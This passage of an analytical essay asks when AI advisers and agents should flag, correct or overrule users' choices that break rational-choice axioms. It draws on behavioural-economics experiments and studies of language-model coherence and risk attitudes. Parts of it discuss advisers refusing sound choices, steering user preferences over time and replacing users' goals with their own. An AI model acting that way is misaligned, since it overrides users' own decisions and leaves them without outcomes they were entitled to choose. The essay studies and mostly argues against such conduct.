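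People who reject the axioms also get the most flags. Only 26 of the 237 participants never broke any of the four axioms, so a system that checked all four would flag the other 211. For 81 people, the violations were clearly either all deliberate or all mistakes. The 55 who broke axioms deliberately broke 1.61 on average, while the other 26 broke 1.31 by mistake. About 72% of the flags on these 81 people would therefore go to those who reject the axioms they broke.

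### False flags from noisy forecasts

Under the outcome benchmark, forecasting errors alone can produce false flags. Suppose two options are equally good for someone, so neither choice is a mistake. The system predicts how much better the unchosen option would have been, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. If it flags a choice whenever the predicted gain exceeds $100, it will wrongly flag this one about 16% of the time. If it compares the choice with five equally good alternatives, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag rises to 58%.

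A larger margin reduces false flags but increases missed errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 choices are ties like this one and the other 100 are mistakes that cost $200 each.

| Margin | Sound choices flagged | Mistakes missed | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 2% | 82% |
| $100 | 16% | 16% | 63% |
| $200 | 2% | 50% | 29% |
| $300 | 0.1% | 84% | 7% |

The 16% is a share of sound choices, while the seven in ten for coherence is a share of flags, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The coherence figure comparable to the 16% is 23%, because the coherence benchmark flagged 176 of the 768 sound results among the clear cases in Herweg and colleagues' data. The outcome figure comparable to the seven in ten is 63%, the share of the outcome system's flags that are false at a margin of $100. The benchmarks look similar here only because of the numbers chosen for the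 example, and the outcome benchmark would do better with better forecasts or more mistakes to find. Ties are also the hardest sound choices to judge. A system with a $100 margin would flag a choice that was actually $100 better than the alternative only 2% of the time.

The outcome benchmark has the advantage that a developer can adjust the margin, whereas under the coherence benchmark a contradiction either breaks an axiom or doesn't, however small the stakes. Missed errors are also harder to count under the coherence benchmark, because some of the 592 checks that found no violation may have missed mistakes that break no axiom. The people who always bet on the same account, whatever the price, made this kind of mistake.

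### Which people bear the errors

In the Dutch panel, older people lost about 5 percentage points more of their budgets to inconsistency than younger people, in a population where scores varied by 12 or 13 points. Flagging people whose scores fall below a cut-off far from the average will usually magnify a small difference between groups. Suppose younger people average 0.90 and older people 0.85, scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.125, and the system flags anyone below 0.70. It would flag about 5% of the younger group and 12% of the older one. The bell curve is only an approximation because real scores can't exceed 1.

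A group can be flagged more often without being wrongly flagged more often. Older people might break axioms by accident more often, in which case a larger share of their flags would be correct. They might instead be more willing to reject the axioms, or find the budget screens harder to use. A developer can find out which explanation is right only by asking members of each group whether they regard their violations as mistakes.

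Outcome benchmarks most often wrongly flag people who are rare in the predictor's data. Suppose the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of $200 for someone with an unusual work history. With the same $100 margin, the system would flag 31% of this person's sound choices instead of 16%. Doubling the margin for such people brings the rate back to 16%, but the system then misses half of their $200 mistakes. People with rare histories will get less accurate feedback at any margin until the forecasts improve.

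Better forecasts don't protect people with unusual goals from being wrongly corrected. If leaving a secure job will cost someone $20,000 in savings and they consider the new work worth it, a system that judges the choice by savings and forecasts them perfectly will always wrongly flag it as a mistake. People with private information face a different problem, because the forecast may be right about everyone who resembles them on record but wrong about them.

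For some choices, the data needed to judge someone's goals may not exist. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) discusses transformative choices, such as having a first child, in which people can't know beforehand how much they will value the result. He argues that even an AI system that draws correct conclusions from all available data can't supply the missing data. He also considers hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two aren't exactly equal. An adviser can help someone commit to one option, but because neither is better, any outcome flag on such a choice would be false.

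Some people also respond to flags more than others. Calorie labels are mainly meant for people with self-control problems, but *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) reviews evidence that the labels affect people without such problems more. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive one. A correction can improve the average choice while burdening people who were already choosing well.

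### Means and ends

The coherence benchmark judges people only against their own choices, but its corrections are means paternalism only in some cases. When someone accepts an axiom and breaks it by accident, correcting them serves a goal they already have. But a person who knowingly takes a dominated gamble to avoid regret has a goal that the axiom leaves out, and correcting them replaces that goal with consistency, which they have rejected. Herweg and colleagues counted most of the clear violations as intentional, so correcting those would be closer to ends paternalism.

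Using an outcome benchmark is ends paternalism only if the system chooses the measure. In one of Sunstein's examples, a shopper asks for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for at least eight hours. A system that warns the shopper about a four-pound model is helping them reach their own goal, as a GPS device does. If it warned against a laptop that met all three conditions because the money would do more good in a pension, it would replace the shopper's goal with another.

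Choices about the future are harder to classify. Suppose a buyer rejects a car that costs $800 more but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. Sunstein would suspect present bias, which he describes as neglect of one's own future that no reasonable discount rate can explain. He acknowledges that calling this a mistake requires treating the buyer as one person over time. A buyer who sees their future self almost as a stranger may be pursuing their present goals well. A system that flags the choice puts the goals of the buyer's whole life ahead of their present goals, and whether it should do so is a question about ends.

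### Choice engines and their critics

Sunstein proposes AI advisers called choice engines, which use some information about a person and their preferences to recommend what to choose. He thinks they could correct for missing information and bias while leaving people free to choose something else. His main argument is that choice engines can be personalized. A label or a tax reaches everyone, including people who don't need it, but a choice engine could address only those who do. Sunstein's test for such steering, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Under that test, the user decides what counts as a good outcome. He also warns that choice engines may have biases of their own and that companies could use them to manipulate customers.

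Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, connects the idea to the argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that this argument leaves out another reason for free choice, that people develop judgement by using it. The essay also objects that the engine decides what someone would want if they were informed and unbiased. The engine therefore partly creates its own standard of error, even if every option remains available.

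A user's own verdict is poor evidence if the adviser talked them into it, and years of steering could have the same effect as one persuasive chat. Villiger describes how a film service can improve its predictions either by learning what a viewer likes or by showing the same kind of film until the viewer comes to like it. An adviser could change users' preferences about careers or savings in the same way. It might wrongly flag their choices at first, but after years of following its advice, users might sincerely agree that those choices were mistakes. The measured rate of false flags would then fall, even though the adviser was no better at judging what users had originally wanted.

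The essay gives only indirect evidence that people lose the ability to judge for themselves. It cites a study in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Learning mathematics differs from deciding whether to move house, and an adult has decades of experience making choices, unlike a student who never practices. The essay also predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation will keep their independence while others give it up, which would make the harm very unequal. It argues for this prediction but gives no measurements to support it.

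In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries that steering that seems harmless on one form becomes more serious when the same few systems shape most of a population's choices. People would then have fewer chances to try different things and learn from the results. He proposes AI systems that ask useful questions and leave the conclusion to the user.

Koralus also disputes Sunstein's claim that some steering is unavoidable. An employer can enroll workers in a pension by default or leave them out, but it can also require everyone to answer a neutrally worded question. This works well for a pension, which comes up rarely and matters a lot. Nobody has the attention to answer such a question about everything, as Koralus accepts, so a system still needs defaults for small choices.

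### When overruling people does better

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) compares free choice with a mandate, which gives everyone the same option. If people's choices are unrelated to what suits them, the best mandate always does at least as well as free choice. In a more realistic case, people choose what suits them with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise choose without regard to it.

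Suppose plan A suits 60% of workers and plan B suits the rest, and that the right plan is worth 1 to a worker and the wrong one 0. A mandate for A is worth 0.6 on average. If workers toss a coin whenever they don't choose well, free choice is worth

$$\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)$$

which exceeds 0.6 once $\alpha$ is above 0.2. Workers need to choose well only one time in five for freedom to be better. If plan A suited 90% of them, they would need to choose well more than four times in five. Showing that people often err is therefore not enough to justify overruling them, because the answer also depends on how much they differ from one another.

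The size of the errors matters too. Manski and Sheshinski point out that behavioral economists have documented many departures from rational choice but have seldom measured the losses they cause. Their example is a 1981 experiment in which people chose between programs to fight a disease, and their choices changed dramatically with the wording. Every program had the same expected result, with 200 people living and 400 dying, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by switching. The switch would count as an error under the coherence benchmark but not under an outcome benchmark that measures expected survivors.

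Inaccurate beliefs can be harmless in the same way. Suppose aggressive treatment is worthwhile for a patient whose risk of disease is above 20%. A patient with a 30% risk who believes it is 60% is badly misinformed but makes the right choice. Another patient, with a 21% risk, believes it is 19% and makes the wrong choice, though the harm is small. The harm from inaccurate beliefs depends on how often they put people on the wrong side of the threshold and how much people lose when that happens.

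A planner seldom knows enough to make these comparisons. Suppose the employer knows that A would suit 60% of workers and B 40%, but not how workers choose. If $C$ is the sum of the two shares, the average value of free choice could be anywhere from

$$\max(0,\, C-1) \quad \text{to} \quad \min(C,\, 1)$$

Here $C$ is 1, so the range runs from 0 to 1. The employer's figures are consistent with everyone picking the wrong plan or everyone picking the right one. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should treat planners as boundedly rational too.

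An AI adviser can't impose a mandate, but a shopping agent that acts without asking comes close. The agent has more information about each user than an employer has about its workers, so it can choose different options for different people, which weakens the argument from diversity. But it still has to identify which of the user's past choices were mistakes, and it can't do that from more records of the same kind of behavior.

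### What people want from an adviser

People facing a difficult decision often want a recommendation. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. In the first, participants imagined choosing between two medical procedures with different risks. They rated the doctor's helpfulness at 4.04 out of 7 when the doctor explained the risks and left the choice to them, and at 4.58 when the doctor also recommended one procedure. In another experiment, participants read about both kinds of doctor, and 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation. The preference appeared only when people found the decision hard. A separate group of 127 physicians split about evenly when predicting which doctor patients would prefer.

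These results support giving advice but not overruling people, because the patient still made the choice. They don't show that the advice was good, since participants liked the recommendation even though neither procedure was objectively better. An AI adviser that confidently flags a choice between equally good options as a mistake might please its users even though the flag is false.

Sunstein distinguishes between making a choice and choosing whether to make it. If a user asks an adviser to pick a phone plan because the subject bores them, picking one respects their wishes, and pressing them to weigh the options themselves would be more paternalistic.

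People who can overrule others have biases of their own. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, ran experiments in which participants could either let someone choose between a lottery and a safe payment or impose one of them. Participants intervened over 60% less often when the chooser fully knew the odds. When participants knew what the chooser preferred, they gave their own preference about as much weight as the chooser's. They also favored safety. When participant and chooser both preferred the safe payment, interveners imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, interveners imposed the lottery in only 52.2%.

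The same could happen with an AI system. If the annotators who judge which advice is sensible favor safe options even for people who like risk, the system may learn to do so too, and would then wrongly flag mainly those people's choices. Grossmann also found that participants who withheld information from choosers were more likely to intervene, so developers should be wary of an adviser that recommends without explaining.

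### What developers' rules say

Published rules for leading models mention user freedom but leave much to judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a framework for how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect user freedom and behave safely. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, describes balancing user autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a few absolute limits but mostly describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, because Anthropic wants Claude to respond well in situations that rules would not cover.

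A commitment to user freedom makes refusal hard to justify when only the user is at risk, but it gives less guidance on milder responses. An adviser can call a sound choice a mistake and still respect the user's freedom, because it has taken away no options. A model that relies on judgement can take account of an unusual goal once the user explains it. But without a stated standard of error, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model flagged a choice because of a contradiction, a forecast or its own view of a good life. They would have to test the model's replies to measure how often it flags sound choices.

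### How sure a system should be

How confident a system needs to be depends on what it does with a flag. Let $p$ be the probability that the choice is a mistake, $G$ the average gain from responding if it is, and $H$ the average harm if it isn't. Responding does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

Suppose switching either corrects a $200 mistake or causes one. The figures below are invented, but they reflect how much each response pressures people who were choosing well. The cost covers the user's time and, for refusal, the trouble and annoyance of being overruled.

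| Response | Mistaken choosers who switch | Sound choosers who switch | Cost to each user | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform: mention a fact or forecast | 20% | 1% | $1 | 7% |
| Ask: find out whether the user meant it | 40% | 3% | $4 | 12% |
| Recommend: name a better option | 60% | 20% | $4 | 28% |
| Set a default: choose unless the user objects | 80% | 50% | $1 | 39% |
| Refuse: decline to carry out the choice | 100% | 100% | $50 | 63% |

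For a recommendation, $G$ is $120 (60% of $200) minus $4, or $116, and $H$ is $40 (20% of $200) plus $4, or $44. The system therefore needs a confidence of 44/160, or about 28%, to recommend. Sunstein also describes steps such as requiring extra clicks or asking whether the user is sure. Where these fall between a recommendation and a refusal would depend on how many sound choosers they deter.

About 30% of the clear violations in Herweg and colleagues' data were mistakes. On these figures, that rate is high enough to justify informing the user or asking a question, and barely high enough to justify a recommendation. But a contradiction doesn't identify which choice to change, so the system has nothing to recommend until the user says more. A coherence flag alone therefore usually justifies nothing stronger than asking.

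An outcome flag identifies a better option, so it can support a recommendation. In the forecasting example, 37% of flags were correct at a margin of $100 and 71% at a margin of $200. The second figure is high enough to justify a refusal, but only if the system is using the right measure. If there is a 20% chance that the user doesn't care about that measure at all, the 71% falls to about 57%, which is enough for a default but not for a refusal. Anyone who agrees with Mill about compulsion would reject this calculation for refusals, however likely the flag is to be correct.

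The order of the responses can change if sound choosers are more likely to switch than mistaken ones. Suppose information works like the calorie labels, so that 5% of mistaken choosers switch and 15% of sound ones do. With the same $1 cost, the system would need 78% confidence that a chooser is mistaken before giving the information, which is more than it needs for a refusal in the table. A developer should therefore test who changes their mind after a message, and not assume that informing people is harmless.

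If a preference learner ignores a past choice and acts on the opposite preference without telling the user, it overrides sound and mistaken choices alike. Even if this takes none of the user's time and doesn't annoy them, $G$ and $H$ are both $200, so the learner needs to be more than 50% sure that the choice was a mistake. A contradiction between two choices usually isn't enough evidence to be that sure about either one.

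## Should a coherent AI ask its users to be coherent?

Developers have good reasons to want AI agents that don't contradict themselves, since an agent with cyclic preferences could lose its user's money. Whether AI systems should hold their users to the same standard depends on how coherent the systems are themselves, and on whether the reasons for wanting coherent agents also apply to people.

### How coherent current models are

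On simple budgeting tasks, language models are about as consistent as people or more so. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a version of the two-account task, with 25 budgets and 100 repetitions. The average CCEI was 1.000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for DeepSeek-V3, 0.980 for a small Qwen model and 0.953 for a small Llama model. Averages in comparable human studies range from 0.881 to 0.980. The two small models became less consistent when they received all 25 budgets in one prompt or had to pick from a list of allocations.

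An agent that always puts the whole budget in the cheaper account maximizes the average payoff and gets a perfect CCEI of 1, whatever its user wants. When Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of different ages, educations and occupations, their CCEI didn't change, although such instructions changed what the models chose in other games. A high score therefore means that a model's choices fit some set of preferences, which may not be the user's.

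In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first. All 12 favored investments with higher returns and lower risk. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

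The same models were sensitive to details that should not matter. A coherent chooser would give options A and B a probability of 50% each when both are the same investment, but nine of the models put more than 95% on one letter. This does no harm when the options are identical, but it could decide a close choice. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. For Google's Gemma 4, the average score on this test corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds. The order of preference was more stable than its strength, so these effects matter mainly when two options are close.

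Models can also be better at judging probabilities than at judging gambles. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In its counterpart, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer a total of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people choose the certain amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

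Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the usual human answer to five of the six questions about preferences, but mostly gave the rational answer to all ten questions about beliefs. For GPT-4, the figures were three of six and eight of ten. On this evidence, an AI adviser could be useful for checking a user's probabilities even if it is no authority on which gambles to prefer. But these models are at least two generations old, and newer ones handle gambles differently.

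*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number of tokens for certain. The researchers estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it treats as equal to the gamble. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Newer models also responded less to changes in wording and layout, apparently because they more often calculate the average payoff.

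Reasoning has a similar effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that when models reasoned before answering, their choices satisfied the expected utility axioms more often, and by default they chose the option with the highest average payoff. But Qwen3, the model the researchers studied most closely, still avoided bets with unknown odds almost entirely.

This kind of consistency can come from ignoring things that matter. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave surprisingly little weight to the stakes or legal constraints and treated each choice as a numerical gamble. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to what the choice was about. It was also less stable, since its certainty equivalent moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time. All the gambles had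 even odds, so the results don't show whether these models would choose A and D.

Models contradict themselves more often when the options aren't simple gambles. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this standard. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The test is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail a sequence. But the models could identify the better versions, ranking them correctly 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons.

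Shopping choices are just as easy to shift. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a routine purchase. That can be sensible, since people do buy better products for special occasions. But models also chose the premium product 36% more often when the buyer was paying with a gift card instead of a checking account, even though the buyer could keep any unspent balance either way. Using larger models or more reasoning did not reliably reduce these effects.

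### From coherent agents to coherent users

The argument for correcting users has three steps. AI agents should be coherent, because an incoherent agent may choose an option that is worse in every respect, or let others exploit it. The same is true of people. AI should therefore correct people when they are incoherent.

The premise about agents is partly right. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showing that language models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences can be directly exploited. For example, suppose an agent gives the doctor's inconsistent figures from earlier, 70% for recovery and 35% for no recovery, and will buy bets at those prices. It pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient recovers and 35 cents for one worth $1 if not. It has then spent $1.05 and will receive $1 whether or not the patient recovers.

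Andrews proposes measuring this kind of incoherence from a model's own answers and training the model to reduce it. The test only compares the answers with one another, so no human needs to label the right ones, but a model with terrible goals or beliefs can still pass. Andrews also warns that the choice of axioms matters. Full expected utility theory rules out any special caution about unknown odds, but such caution may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. The danger of a guaranteed loss is therefore a good reason to make an agent's betting prices consistent, but not to train it to obey every axiom.

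An agent can obey every axiom even if its users don't. Andrews suggests testing a model in one role at a time, since its answers in different roles need not agree. An agent that buys cautious investments for one client and risky ones for another isn't contradicting itself. An agent that chooses gambles A and D for a single user can also be consistent in pursuing its own objective of carrying out that user's choices. An outsider who recorded only the gambles would find a violation of independence, but that violation would come from the user's preferences.

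### Reasons that apply mainly to agents

Scale is one reason to demand more consistency from agents than from people. A shopper who chooses a worse phone plan because it came first on the list overpays for one person, while a widely used agent with the same habit may overpay for millions. Buchanan and Foster add that when many delegated choices meet in one market, a model's attitude to risk can affect how that market allocates resources.

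Agents also face adversaries who can study them in advance. A dishonest seller could ask a public model thousands of questions, find a pair of offers on which its choices are inconsistent, and use them against every customer whose agent runs on that model. People are harder to exploit this way because they don't answer thousands of questions for a stranger, no two have identical preferences, and they tend to notice when they lose money.

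An agent must also be predictable to the people it serves. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust an agent when its choices in one situation are no guide to its choices in another. A user who authorizes an agent to spend up to $500 on flights needs some idea of what it will buy. The user doesn't owe the agent the same predictability, and may take the train this month and fly the next without explaining why. People do owe some consistency to others who rely on them, such as business partners, but that duty covers their promises, not their preferences among gambles.

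Finally, an agent spends someone else's money. An employee who gambles with a client's savings does something wrong, even if the same gamble would be acceptable with their own money. A user who spends a dollar of their own on a whim harms nobody else and may enjoy it.

Some of the reasons for an AI to be coherent also apply to its users. Both have reason to avoid a trade that leaves them with less of everything they care about, or a gamble with a lower chance of every prize. Acting on contradictory beliefs can also cause harm. An adviser can point out such problems as mistakes in achieving the user's own goals. These reasons justify warning people about specific losses, but not asking them to obey transitivity or independence in every choice.

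### If exploiting people becomes cheap

The strongest case for correcting users is that money pumps may start to occur. Arkes and colleagues found no record of a trader repeatedly exploiting a real person's cyclic preferences, but at the time, finding and exploiting such a person took skilled human labor. Software could eliminate almost all of that labor.

Suppose a seller can make $2 a round from a person's preference reversals, and the person stops trading after three rounds. A human trader who earns $30 an hour and needs half an hour to find the reversals spends $15 to make $6. A program that does the same job for 10 cents makes a profit of $5.90, or $5.9 million from a million such customers. These figures are invented, but they show how automated traders could profit from a weakness too small to be worth a human trader's time. Learning from losses would also protect people less, because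 the program could move on to someone new.

To support this case, researchers would need to show that sellers can find contradictions in the data they have. This is harder than finding them in a model, because a person's consistency varies a lot from one test to the next. Researchers would also need to show that inconsistent people lose more than consistent people who deal with the same sellers. Otherwise the losses might come from hidden fees or misleading descriptions, which affect consistent people too. Consistency also doesn't protect a buyer from a seller who learns that they would pay up to $90 for a $50 coat and charges them $90.

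Most importantly, anyone who wants an AI to ask its users to be coherent would need to show that resolving contradictions protects people better than simpler defenses. A randomized trial could compare three groups of people who buy from automated sellers. One group would get no help, another would have an adviser that warns them when a series of trades would leave them worse off, and a third would have an adviser that also asks them to resolve contradictions in their preferences. If average losses were $40, $12 and $11, the warnings would account for nearly all of the reduction. If they were $40, $35 and $10, there would be a serious case for asking people to be more consistent.

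Warnings might work less well when there is no obvious loop of trades, as when the user who holds D pays a trader $1 to withhold an offer to swap B for A. But an agent could protect this user without changing any preferences by committing in advance to decline the swap. The user would then have no reason to pay the trader.

### Carrying out a plan the user may regret

Such a commitment isn't always what the user wants. Suppose the user delegates a two-stage gamble. It has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between A (a guaranteed $3,000) and B (an 80% chance of $4,000), and otherwise pays nothing. Planning to take A is equivalent to choosing C (a 25% chance of $3,000), and planning to take B is equivalent to choosing D (a 20% chance of $4,000). The user prefers D to C, so beforehand they prefer the plan to take B, but on reaching the choice they prefer A.

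| Agent | What it takes | Odds at the start | Preference it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan | B | 20% chance of $4,000 | The later wish for A |
| Follows the present wish | A | 25% chance of $3,000 | The earlier preference for D over C |
| Asks when the choice arrives | Probably A | Probably a 25% chance of $3,000 | Probably the earlier preference |

The agent that keeps the plan makes what McClennen called a resolute choice. Software may be better at this than people, because it can follow an instruction without being tempted to drop it. This agent gives the user exactly the odds they wanted at the start, and a trader can't profit from the user's change of mind. But it would still take B if the user's rent had since gone up and they now badly needed the $3,000.

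The agent that follows the user's present wish avoids that problem, but the user then starts out with odds they liked less and might have paid to avoid. A user who knew the agent would behave this way could reasonably decide not to delegate.

The timing of the question largely determines the answer, so asking isn't neutral. An agent that asks only when the choice arrives will usually end up with A, just like one that follows the user's present wish. If it asks only beforehand, it will end up with B. A better approach is to ask beforehand what to do if the user later changes their mind. The user can then tell the agent to hold them to the plan, or leave the final decision until later. If they don't answer, the agent should let them change their mind, because they may have learned something since making the plan.

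The agent should also find out why the user likes certainty, because some users have no conflict to resolve. Recall the user who would regret turning down a guaranteed $3,000 and then winning nothing. With the utilities from that example, A is worth 78 and B is worth 76 once regret is included. If this user will find out that they reached the choice, the plans are worth

$$\text{take A: } 0.25 \times 78 = 19.5 \qquad\qquad \text{take B: } 0.25 \times 76 = 19$$

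so they should plan to take A from the start. If they have asked to learn only the final result, they won't know whether they ever turned down the $3,000. The plan to take B is then worth 20% of 100, or 20, and they never reach a moment when they wish for A. In both cases, one plan is best throughout. The conflict is real only for someone who wants the guarantee for another reason, such as peace of mind while waiting for the result.

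The agent also can't assume that a user who chose D over C will want the plan to take B. Some students in Benjamin and colleagues' retirement experiment chose differently when a gamble came in two stages, so the agent should describe the gamble both ways before it records a plan.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Instead of asking, an agent could resolve the conflict by fitting one consistent set of preferences to the user's choices. It would then have to give up either A or D. The user's choices don't determine which one, so the outcome may depend on the model's own attitude to risk.

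A common way to describe that attitude is to give a payment of $x$ dollars a utility of $x^{\rho}$. When $\rho$ is 1, only the average payoff matters, and lower values mean more caution. An agent of this kind prefers A to B when

$$3000^{\rho} > 0.8 \times 4000^{\rho}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \rho < \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.75} \approx 0.776$$

It chooses A and C below this cut-off, and B and D above it. In the test by Mikaelson and colleagues, the cut-off corresponds to a certainty equivalent of about 8.2 tokens. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57, so it would repair the user's choices to A and C. GPT-5.1's was 9.29, so it would repair them to B and D. This calculation assumes that a model treats thousands of dollars as it treats a few tokens, which may be false. Still, it illustrates how a software update could reverse an agent's decisions without any change in the user. If the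 user needed the $3,000 for rent, the newer agent would have created a 20% chance that the user couldn't pay it.

Models of the same period differ too. Buchanan and Foster found that all 12 of their models were risk-averse, but the most cautious was nearly four times as averse as the least. They describe the value of an investment as

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures risk aversion. Consider a cautious investment with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a bold one with 12% and 30%.

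| Model | $\beta$ | Value of the cautious investment | Value of the bold investment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 5.2 | 8.8 | Bold |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 3.0 | 0.1 | Cautious |

Two people who give the same vague instruction, "invest this sensibly," could end up with very different savings because their apps use different models. Buchanan and Foster measured answers that models gave without reasoning, and a model that reasons first may well be closer to risk-neutral. In that case, the same model could repair a user's choices differently depending on whether its reasoning mode was on.

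Prompts can also change how much risk a model takes. When Tak and colleagues instructed Qwen3 to simulate even mild fear, it stopped gambling. Developers should check whether an anxious message from a user has a similar effect, since someone worried about money may not want an agent that refuses every risk.

Developers can set the attitude deliberately. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a Llama model toward two target values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On investments that weren't in the training data, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Developers can therefore match an agent to a user whose attitude is known. But the formula they trained on is a form of expected utility, so a developer who used it for the user who wants both A and D would still be choosing which one to discard.

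Users may not notice that an agent's attitude differs from their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they would, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. He, Shorrer and Xia also show mathematically that such beliefs can lead people to delegate too much. People with unusual preferences may even fare better, because they are less likely to trust an agent with a choice it would get wrong.

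Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk depends partly on its job. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes agents that represent a user from agents that are tools for getting good results. A representative should choose as the user would. Developers might reasonably set or limit a tool's attitude to risk, as financial advisers do when they offer clients a few ready-made portfolios. It can also be unclear which attitude to copy, because someone who wants every investment to be safe may also want to be safe from poverty in retirement, and very safe investments may not grow enough for that.

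It also depends on why the user is cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser secretly takes a huge risk with their retirement savings and makes a little extra money. The client has lost nothing they value if caution was only a way to get money, but they have lost something if they also cared about avoiding the risk, even though the bet paid off. Similarly, switching a user from A to B may help if they took the guaranteed $3,000 only as a way to get money, but not if they valued the guarantee itself.

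A developer can test whether an agent's decision comes from the user or from the model by giving the user's record to two versions of the agent, one fine-tuned to be cautious and the other to be nearly risk-neutral. If both choose A, the record probably contains enough information to determine the choice. If the cautious version chooses A and the other chooses B, the decision comes from the model's attitude to risk, and the agent should ask the user before acting.
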